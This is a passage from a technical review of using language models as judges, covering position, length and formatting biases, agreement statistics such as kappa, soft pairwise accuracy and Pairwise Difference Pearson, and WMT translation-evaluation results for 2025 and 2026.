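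There is firmer evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues had each model score the same text on three scales, then converted the scores to a common range. Each model's three scores agreed closely on toxicity (0.95 on average) but much less on chat answers (0.74), so a team that changes its scale halfway through a project can't safely compare the old scores with the new ones.

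Adding a reference can matter far more than the scale. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge stories, essays, reports and contracts, and checked whether it put pairs of texts in the same order as 36 people with a background in writing. When the prompt contained a rubric and a reference, usually a professional's text, GPT-5.2 agreed with them on 88% to 92% of pairs, depending on the task. Without the reference, agreement fell to between 56% and 72%. It fell most, from 92% to 56%, on texts that the models had written from scratch (guessing would give 50%). Removing the rubric but keeping the reference lowered agreement by 10 to 20 percentage points.

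*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found a much smaller effect in tests that mostly involved following instructions. A reference raised average accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% for 11 open models, but only from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Perhaps strong models need little help to recognise a good answer to a short request, whereas a professional's essay sets a standard that the instruction does not convey. Feng and colleagues also designed their prompt around a reference, so it may simply work badly without one.

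The choice between pointwise and pairwise prompts depends on the purpose. Pairwise verdicts are easier to distort. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), features that sway the judge without improving the answer reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Pairwise prompts can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. The model still picked winners in direct comparisons, but for many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

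Seeing two texts together helps a judge tell which is better when the difference is small but real. When Popov and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Flash two translations together, it agreed with the linguists on the better one in 73.3% of cases, up from 68.0% when it assessed them separately. However, it found only 32.5% of the errors, down from 38.9%. A developer would therefore do better to show the judge both translations when choosing between two systems, but one at a time when looking for errors to fix.

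### Order, length and formatting

When a language model compares two texts, the order in which they appear can change its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts changed with the order. They usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came before the summaries and the second if it came after.

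*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports almost no order bias in five judges and suggests that better training has removed it. However, the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge only had to notice that the answers were the same. Order matters more when the texts differ slightly and the judge has to choose. Newer models also vary widely. *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no order bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of summaries, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second.

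The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. Zarei and colleagues tried to prevent the conflicts by letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it analyse both summaries in writing before deciding. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, but the "Equal" option alone sometimes increased it.

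Much of the gain came from judges answering "Equal". With both changes in place, they gave that answer in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner both times for only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so nobody knows whether people would have called those summaries equal. Soumik did compare verdicts with human preferences, and found that reversing the order, adding a rubric and asking for step-by-step reasoning together raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, to 69.5%, and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to rule out chance.

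Length can also sway a judge. In Zarei and colleagues' first round, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, although winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. A longer summary can contain more facts, so some of those wins were probably deserved. The researchers then set a length for each summary and had a program send back every draft that missed it by more than 10%. This reduced the longer summary's share of wins to 57%. Only someone who controls the systems being tested can use this remedy, and it suits summaries better than chatbot answers, whose proper length depends on the question.

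Soumik tested length and formatting separately, using pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In the other, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

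| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The judges would be right to prefer markdown if readers found it easier to read. To check, Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two people, who chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is wide.

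Stripping the markup from both answers before judging removes formatting as a cue, but it would be a mistake where layout is part of the task, as in a table. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests remedies that leave the answers unchanged, such as warning the judge about the bias or having it criticise its own verdict. In its demanding formatting test, the wrong answers have neat equations and step headings, while the right answers are plain text.

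Better models show less of these biases but still have them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests a dozen kinds of bias and reports an average bias rate of 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For length bias alone, the rates were 66% and 11%.

### One altered sentence in a long document

A judge may also give too little weight to one wrong sentence in an otherwise faithful text. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of Wikipedia passages, 1 to 19 sentences long, that differed in a single sentence. The difference was an inserted "not", an "and" swapped with "or", or a replaced name. Seven judges scored each pair's similarity in meaning from 0 to 100.

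Every judge penalised negation most and swapping "and" and "or" least. For a lone sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scales and texts differ, but negation affected these scores much more clearly than it affected BERTScore, which fell by an average of 0.011.

The penalty shrank in longer passages, by very different amounts depending on the model. When a "not" was added to one sentence in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. With a pass mark of 90, these two models from the same company would give nearly opposite results. Neither is plainly wrong, because most of the passage is unchanged. But if the passage were a medical record and the altered sentence were about an allergy, overall similarity would be the wrong thing to measure.

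GPT-4o and Gemma 4 also scored pairs up to 5 or 6 points lower when the altered sentence came in the first half of the passage, while for the other judges the difference was at most about one point. Surrounding the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article usually raised the score, by as much as 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest this is because the sentence then has nothing nearby to contradict.

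They also tried three other prompts on Gemma 4. Their original rubric described what each quarter of the scale meant. Deleting those descriptions reduced the effect of a negated sentence's location from 6.0 points to 0.9, but it also raised the average score of passages with a negation from 81 to 91, so the judge became less sensitive to the error. A stricter rubric, which reserves top marks for complete equivalence, lowered that average to 64.

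The most elaborate prompt had Gemma 4 extract the facts from each passage so that a program could compare the two lists. This prompt failed a basic check, because a passage compared with itself scored only 58 on average. Gemma 4 often extracted different facts from the same text each time. None of the four prompts asked the judge to list the differences between the passages. That would be closer to what error-listing judges do in translation, and would probably suit this task better than a similarity score.

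## How agreement with people is measured

An agreement statistic summarizes in one number how closely an evaluator's scores match people's ratings. The choice of statistic can change which of two evaluators appears to agree better with people. The example below is invented and small enough to check by hand. People, a model judge and a similarity metric each score translations of four passages by two systems, A and B.

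| | People: A | People: B | Judge: A | Judge: B | Metric: A | Metric: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 80 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Passage 2 | 70 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Passage 3 | 90 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Passage 4 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| **Average** | **75** | **70** | **87.5** | **85** | **0.75** | **0.76** |

People and the judge both give system A the higher average score, while the metric gives it to B. On individual passages, the metric agrees with people more often. It scores the translation people prefer higher on passages 1, 2 and 4, while the judge does so only on passage 4 and gives both translations the same score on the other three. The judge would be more useful to a developer deciding which system to release, but the metric might be more useful for picking the better translation of each passage.

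### Three correlations

The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With $h_i$ for the human score of output $i$, $m_i$ for the evaluator's score, and bars for averages, it is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Across the eight translations in the example, $r$ is 0.88 for the judge and 0.87 for the metric. Both correlations come mostly from passage 4, which everyone scored lowest. Pearson's $r$ doesn't depend on the scale an evaluator uses, so adding 10 to every score or halving every score leaves it unchanged. It is also sensitive to outliers. In an example from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), adding one point far from the others gives a noisy metric a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

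The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and applies the same formula. An evaluator that gets the order right therefore has a high correlation, even if its scores follow a curve instead of a line. But ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they are nearly equal or differ widely. In the example, the metric has a higher Spearman correlation than the judge, 0.95 to 0.77, because the judge gave six of the eight translations the same score.

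Kendall's tau, used above to test G-Eval, depends on the number of pairs that people and the evaluator put in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$. Without ties, it is:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in the right order) minus one. GPT-4's 89.8% accuracy on pairs of translation systems in 2023 therefore corresponds to a tau of about 0.80. Like Spearman's correlation, tau ignores the size of the differences. It also needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can change which evaluator scores highest.

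### Agreement beyond chance

Correlations suit scores. For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept using the labels at the same rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, a model judge and six annotators labelled whether responses broke given rules. The judge agreed with an annotator 86.7% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71. From these two figures, the agreement expected by chance works out at about 54%.

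Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are harmful and a judge labels all 100 harmless. It agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A judge that correctly flags three of the five and wrongly flags two harmless answers reaches 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.58. If half the answers were harmful and the judge flagged half, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. Basic kappa also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5.

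Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and ordered scales:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so a 4 and a 5 can count as closer than a 1 and a 5. Alpha falls if one rater is consistently more generous than the others, but you can't tell from a low value whether the cause is generosity or random error, or which rater is responsible.

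When nearly all outputs have the same score, $D_e$ is so small that a few mismatches can push alpha to zero or below. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this problem in ratings of commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe code changes. For 85 of the 400 messages, all six raters gave the same score for how well the message explained the reason for the change. On those 85 messages, the alphas of five newer judges ranged from −0.33 to 0.30, which He and colleagues attributed to the skewed scores.

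### Single outputs and whole systems

The averages in the example illustrate system-level agreement, in which each system has one human score and one evaluator score. Averaging hides many errors on single passages, as it did with Kim and colleagues' damaged references, but it does not remove an evaluator's consistent preference for one system's style.

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) traces the system-level statistics used in the WMT translation contests. The organisers began with Spearman correlation in 2007 but found it unstable when systems were close in quality. They switched to Pearson correlation in 2014, then found that a few very bad systems could dominate the result. In 2021 they adopted pairwise accuracy, which, like Spearman, ignores the size of the differences between systems.

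Pairwise accuracy can also combine results across language pairs. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) points out that one metric's scores can have different scales in different language pairs, which rules out a single Pearson or Spearman correlation over all of them. Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem because it only counts correct orderings.

At the segment level, researchers can calculate one correlation over all outputs, or calculate one for each passage or each system and average the results. An evaluator can raise its correlation over all outputs by recognising difficult passages, but this doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same passage.

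Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, show how large this credit can be. One evaluator in their English-to-German data is given only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings over all outputs is still 0.26, higher than BERTScore's 0.20.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy gives an evaluator full credit for ordering two systems correctly and none for ordering them wrongly, even when people could barely tell which was better. It can also take only a limited number of values. In one set of 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, Thompson and colleagues found only 11 distinct accuracies among 21 metrics.

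Their remedy, soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), compares how confident people and the evaluator are about each pair. To measure confidence, a program takes the two systems' scores, randomly swaps them on some passages and recalculates the average difference. It does this 1,000 times. The share of trials in which system $i$'s lead over system $j$ is at least as large as the real one is the p-value $p_{ij}$. A value near 0 means strong evidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 means strong evidence that $j$ is better, and 0.5 means that the scores do not separate them. With $p^h$ for people, $p^m$ for the evaluator and $N$ systems:

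$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|\right)$$

Four passages allow only 16 combinations of swaps, so the example needs no random trials. People's scores favour A by 20 points in total, and 3 of the 16 combinations produce a lead at least that large, so $p^h$ is 0.19. The corresponding value for the judge is 8 of 16, or 0.50, because its preference for A comes entirely from passage 4. For the metric, the value is 11 of 16, or 0.69. The judge's SPA is therefore 1 − |0.19 − 0.50| = 0.69 and the metric's is 0.50. Plain pairwise accuracy would have given the judge 1 and the metric 0, which overstates what four passages can establish.

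On the set with 14 systems, SPA gave all 21 metrics different values. The difference between metrics was statistically significant in 163 of the 210 pairs under SPA, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. However, SPA depends partly on how many passages people rated, because more ratings push the human p-values towards 0 or 1.

### Ties and tie calibration

Good translation systems often produce translations of equal quality. In the English-to-German data from 2022, professional annotators gave the same score to 53% of pairs of translations of the same passage, usually because neither contained an error. Deutsch and colleagues found that Kocmi and Federmann's GPT-4 judge gave the same score to 70% of these pairs, while the trained metric COMET-22 did so for only 1%.

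Older versions of Kendall's tau handle ties badly. One leaves out pairs that people tied and counts every tie by the evaluator as an error, so a tie can never help the evaluator. The GPT-4 judge ranked 15th of 18 evaluators under that version and first under another, tau-b. Tau-b is undefined when an evaluator gives every translation of a passage the same score, and researchers dropped such passages from the average. An evaluator could therefore raise its result by giving every translation the same score on passages that were hard to judge.

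Deutsch and colleagues proposed a simpler statistic. For every pair of translations of the same passage, the evaluator is right if it agrees with people on which is better, or if both give a tie. With $T_{hm}$ for pairs tied by both, $T_h$ for pairs tied only by people, and $T_m$ for pairs tied only by the evaluator:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C+T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

An evaluator that scores to many decimal places almost never gives ties, which would lower its accuracy. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating any two scores closer than a threshold as equal. The program tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. For the GPT-4 judge, that threshold was 4 points out of 100. The judge ranked sixth on this statistic.

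In the four-passage example, no human ratings tie, so a threshold cannot raise accuracy, which stays at 25% for the judge and 75% for the metric.

The baseline for these percentages is an evaluator that gives every translation the same score. It is right whenever people tie, so it scored 53.4% on the English-to-German data, compared with 60.5% for the best metric. On English-to-Spanish data from 2024, Dilanni and Deutsch report accuracies between 68.0% and 68.9% for all 26 evaluators, including two that could not tell one translation of a passage from another. The thresholds also do not always carry over to new data, because the best threshold depends on how often people tie.

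### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Tie-calibrated accuracy still treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Dilanni and Deutsch's Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP) accounts for the size of each preference without comparing translations of different passages. For every pair of translations of the same passage, it subtracts one human score from the other, then does the same with the evaluator's scores. It includes each pair in both directions so that the order of the systems does not matter. PDP is the Pearson correlation between the human differences and the evaluator's differences, pooled over all passages.

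Because every difference also appears with the opposite sign, the averages are zero and the formula becomes simple. With $\Delta h$ and $\Delta m$ for the two differences in each pair:

$$\text{PDP} = \frac{\sum \Delta h\,\Delta m}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\Delta m)^2}}$$

In the example, the human differences between A and B are 5, −5, 10 and 10. (Including the reverse directions doubles every sum and leaves the result unchanged.) The judge's differences are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so its PDP is 100 divided by √(250 × 100), which is 0.63. The metric's differences are 0.01, −0.02, −0.06 and 0.03, so its PDP is −0.13. The metric gave the better translation a higher score on three passages, but by small margins, and its largest margin was in favor of the translation of passage 3 that people rated lower. The two segment-level statistics therefore rank the judge and the metric in opposite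 orders.

Dilanni and Deutsch support PDP with an experiment on kinds of error. For each kind, they imagined an evaluator that detected every error of that kind and nothing else. PDP tended to rank these evaluators by the severity of the errors they detected (a Spearman correlation of 0.74), while the ranking from tie-calibrated accuracy depended less on severity (0.30) and more on the number of errors. A developer who cares about serious mistakes would probably prefer PDP. Its main weakness, shared with every Pearson correlation, is that a single extreme score can distort it.

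They also point to extra rounds of human ratings, which ranked first and second under PDP but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy on English-to-German translations from 2023. This is evidence for PDP only if people rate better than automatic evaluators, which can't be assumed when the question is whether those evaluators have caught up with people.

In 2025, WMT measured agreement with people using SPA and tie-calibrated accuracy (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). It replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with PDP in 2026. The 2026 annotators saw three translations at once, so they could compare them directly (WMT, 2026).

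### The human ceiling

People disagree about quality, sometimes widely. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, ten annotators each scored 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. An evaluator cannot agree with every rater when the raters disagree, so its agreement with people needs to be compared with how well people agree with one another.

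Test theory treats a rating as true quality plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true quality. The attenuation formula shows how unreliability lowers a correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h\,R_m}$$

$R_h$ is the reliability of the human ratings and $R_m$ is the reliability of the evaluator's scores. Suppose one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, which means that the ratings of two such people correlate at 0.5. An evaluator that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

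Averaging several people helps, because their random errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of $k$ people, each with reliability $R$, is:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

If four people's ratings each have a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average a reliability of 2/2.5, or 0.8, and a perfect evaluator's correlation with that average rises to √0.8, or 0.89. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine annotators correlated at 0.967 with one another, so the same formula gives their average a reliability of 0.996. Random error in their ratings therefore can't explain any sizeable disagreement between that average and an AI judge.

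The same arithmetic can make a judge that is worse than a person look better. Suppose we add a judge with no random error to the four people, and its correlation with true quality is 0.65. Each person's correlation is 0.71, so the judge is the weakest of the five.

| Compared with | Judge | One of the four people |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| An average of people | 0.58 (all four) | 0.61 (the other three) |

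In both rows, the person correctly scores higher than the judge. But studies often compare the judge's agreement with the average rating (0.58) to people's agreement with one another (0.50). The average is an easier target than one person's ratings, so these studies are wrong to conclude that the judge agrees with people better than they agree among themselves.

He and colleagues avoid this by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. In one of their tests, the judge had appeared to be ahead but fell behind under this method. They also compare the judge with individual raters, as *EUDAIMONIA* does. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa with individual annotators is 0.71, while the kappa between pairs of annotators is 0.76. *Hy-MT3* has the opposite problem. Its standard is the average of the ten annotators' own scores after experts revised them,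 which gives each annotator an advantage over the judge.

The right ceiling for a judge's agreement with people depends on what the judge is for. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports two ceilings. The first is a held-out rater's agreement with the others, which shows what a typical person achieves and is the relevant level if the judge is to replace one person. The second is set by the reliability of the averaged rating, which limits what an ideal evaluator could achieve. A judge that scores between the two agrees with the raters better than a typical person does but could still improve.

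Looking only at outputs on which people disagree also gives a model judge a misleading advantage over human raters. On the code summaries that divided their raters most, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with the median rating on adequacy at an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45, while people's agreement with one another was close to zero. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to determine which summaries counted as disputed. The human judge had a similar lead. Selecting outputs because two raters disagree guarantees low agreement between those two, whether the third rater is a person or a model.

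Some researchers divide an observed correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability to estimate what it would be without random error. An observed 0.58 with a reliability of 0.8 becomes 0.65. The correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If both overrate long answers, their shared bias counts as true agreement. The correction also doesn't show whether the raters value the right things. Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers both produced reliable averages, so correcting for noise would not have revealed a problem with either group's standard.

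### High correlation, wrong scores

An evaluator's scores can correlate perfectly with people's ratings and still be consistently too high or too low. If a judge scores every answer 15 points higher than people do, its Pearson correlation with their ratings is 1. The ranking of the answers is unaffected, but with a pass mark of 70, answers that people rated 55 will pass.

A compressed range causes a similar problem. Suppose a judge's score is always 80 plus a tenth of the human score. The correlation is again 1, but answers that people rate at 50 and 90 get 85 and 89. If a system improves by five points on the human scale, the judge's score rises by only half a point, which rounding to whole numbers could hide. The judge in the four-passage example has both faults. Its scores average 14 points above people's, and its gap between the systems is half as wide as theirs.

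Rare errors are harder to notice because they barely affect the overall statistic. Suppose people rate 1,000 medical answers. The 990 safe answers have an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, and the judge gives each of them exactly the human score. People give the ten dangerous answers 0, but the judge gives each of them 70. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.91 with the human scores. To find this kind of fault, researchers need to collect enough examples of the rare error and report how many the judge detects.

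A judge is calibrated in this sense if its scores mean the same thing as people's scores, which is different from calibrating a threshold for ties. Measuring this takes little extra work. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, reports the average difference between judge and human scores alongside their Spearman correlation. The average difference reveals a constant offset, and plotting the judge's scores against people's would also reveal a compressed range.

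### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Evaluators' agreement with people should be compared on the same outputs. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, MaTESe, a metric that marks errors, had a higher tau-b than MetricX, 0.281 to 0.270. But MaTESe gave so many ties that its result covered only 773 passages, compared with 1,133 for MetricX. On those 773 passages, MetricX led by 0.296 to 0.281.

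The mix of good and bad outputs matters as much as their number. If a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, its correlation with true quality is 0.89 when the outputs' quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, but 0.45 when that standard deviation is 5, even though the judge is equally accurate in both cases. A correlation measured on a mixture of weak and strong systems therefore can't be compared directly with one measured on strong systems alone. *M-GATE*'s developers balanced their sample across score bands, which adds more poor outputs, and the wider range would tend to raise the correlation, so the sample is not clearly the stricter test they describe.

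Every evaluator also has to be compared with the same human standard, which means the same raters, criterion and number of ratings behind each average. Researchers should choose the level at which they measure agreement, the way of grouping outputs and the rule for ties before they see the results, and apply these choices to every evaluator. If a metric has a reference and a judge has only the source text, the comparison reflects the difference in inputs as well as the difference in method. Researchers should tune prompts and pass marks on separate data, because adjusting a judge's prompt on the test outputs gives the judge an advantage over a fixed formula.

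The difference between two evaluators may depend on which outputs were tested. He et al. estimate this uncertainty by drawing 2,000 random samples of the outputs, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap between the judge and people each time. The same method works for the gap between a judge and a metric, as long as both are recalculated on the same sample.

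## Translation: the largest direct comparison

Each year WMT runs two linked contests. In the first, developers enter translation systems, and professional translators rate part of the output. In the second, developers enter evaluators, and the organisers compare the evaluators' scores with those ratings. The 2025 round covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. Its 48 evaluators included BERTScore, YiSi-1, trained metrics such as COMET-22, and 12 general-purpose language models that all got the same prompt from the organisers.

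The last two rounds seem to contradict each other. In 2025, semantic-similarity metrics were better than model judges at predicting which of two translations of a passage people preferred, but in 2026 the best model judges were much better than the metrics.

### How people rated the translations

WMT's recent rating methods include MQM and Error Span Annotation (ESA). Under MQM, an annotator marks errors, and each major error subtracts five points and each minor error one. Under ESA, the annotator marks errors and their severity without categorizing them, then sets an overall score from 0 to 100. A translation marked with one major and two minor errors always scores −7 under MQM, but under ESA one annotator might give it 60 and another 80, depending on how much the errors bother them. In 2025, WMT used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the other 14.

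Contrastive ESA, new in 2026, shows annotators several translations of the same document on one screen. They score in steps of five, and the guidelines describe each band of the scale. A score of 85 or more means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and a score between 45 and 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on English-to-Japanese translations from the 2025 contest. Showing annotators three translations at once instead of one reduced the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54. Two annotators' scores for the same translation still differed by 17 points on average, down only slightly from 20. Annotators who rated a translation twice were no more consistent with themselves than with one translation on the screen.

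### 2025: judges ahead on systems, metrics ahead on passages

The table gives average agreement with human ratings over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy, and the segment-level figure is tie-calibrated accuracy.

| Evaluator | Sees a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| o3 with a reference | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
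| o3 without a reference | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (GEMBA-v2) | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control: translation only | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best evaluator for choosing between two translation systems. For choosing between two translations of one passage, YiSi-1 was best, and chrF, which only counts shared characters, was almost as good.

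The control in the last row is a small trained model that is given neither the source text nor a reference, so it can't check whether a translation has the right meaning. It still beat GPT-4.1 at segment level. It can detect clumsy wording, and perhaps patterns typical of weaker systems, which was enough to order nearly half of the pairs the way people did. It was far behind at system level.

Part of the judges' segment-level deficit comes from the lack of a reference translation. The organisers' 12 models were given only the source and the translation to be scored, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore compared that translation with a professional's. One team entered OpenAI's o3 both with and without the reference. The reference raised its segment-level accuracy from 0.499 to 0.549, almost level with BERTScore, but made little difference at system level.

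Ties probably explain much of the rest. A second control, which uses only the source text and therefore rates every pair as a tie, scored 0.193, so people preferred one of the two translations in about 81% of pairs. A coin toss would therefore be right about 40% of the time, while Claude 4 was right 35% of the time. Claude 4 ranks whole systems better than any metric, so it is unlikely to be worse than chance at comparing their translations. It more likely gave many translations the same round score, and tie calibration can't separate equal scores.

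GPT-4.1 mini is smaller than GPT-4.1 and also had no reference translation, but it reached 0.533 with an updated version of Kocmi and Federmann's GEMBA method. This result supports the idea that the judges' weakness was not simply a failure to recognise good translations.

Lavie and colleagues, who organised the contest, called it surprising that the older metrics did so well and suggested several possible causes. They had picked source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate. Each text was a paragraph instead of a single sentence, so there were fewer texts per language pair. The contest also included more languages than before, and translation quality varied more.

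They tested two further explanations. Switching from soft to plain pairwise accuracy changed no figure in the system-level column by more than 0.008, so the choice between those two statistics wasn't the cause. That check didn't cover tie-calibrated accuracy, on which the metrics led. Leaving out translation systems that were probably tuned to automatic metrics raised COMET-22's system-level score to 0.770 but barely changed the scores of YiSi-1 and GPT-4.1.

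The metrics also did better with good references. In five language pairs people ranked the reference above every translation system, and in three they ranked it around the middle. BERTScore's system-level agreement was 0.148 lower in the three pairs with weaker references, and YiSi-1's was 0.163 lower, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower. The two groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole drop, but an effect is plausible because BERTScore and YiSi-1 score a translation by its similarity to the reference.

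English to Italian and English to Maasai had no reference translations, so BERTScore and YiSi-1 could not be used. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.725 at system level on those two pairs. At segment level it scored 0.496, about the same as the control given only the translation (0.492).

### 2026: the best judges lead at both levels

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs, and WMT asked teams that could not run all of them to prioritise eight. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Tencent's *Hy-MT3* reproduces ten rows of their results for the eight priority pairs, and the table below gives seven of those rows. The segment-level measure is now Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), while the system-level measure is still soft pairwise accuracy.

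| Evaluator | Sees a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (gemba-poly) | no | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol beat every metric at both levels without using a reference translation. The judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, did slightly better than BERTScore but worse than chrF at both levels. In 2026, therefore, whether a model judge beat a metric depended on which judge and which metric were compared.

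Tencent also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the same ratings. TransRubric checks a translation against a list of criteria, notes the type and severity of each problem, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scored 0.744 at segment level and 0.920 at system level, practically the same as the organisers' entry using that model. The list of problems may be useful to a developer, but it barely improved agreement with human ratings.

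The rows that Tencent reproduced include no small open models, so they can't illustrate the organisers' subtitle. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, does support it. They prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to give a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. At system level, the models agreed with people more closely than trained metrics did. That would be a clear advance on 2025, when Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter Aya Expanse scored 0.527 and 0.576 at system level, about the same as the control that sees only the translation. A system-level result is weak evidence of how well a small model compares two translations of one passage.

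### What caused the reversal

The result reversed only at segment level. At system level, the best judge led BERTScore by 0.079 in 2025 and by 0.066 in 2026, measured with nearly the same statistic.

The two years' segment-level figures are on different scales, because one is an accuracy and the other a correlation. GPT-4.1's 0.489 and Gemini's 0.736 therefore cannot be used to measure how much judges improved. The order of the evaluators within each year can still be compared.

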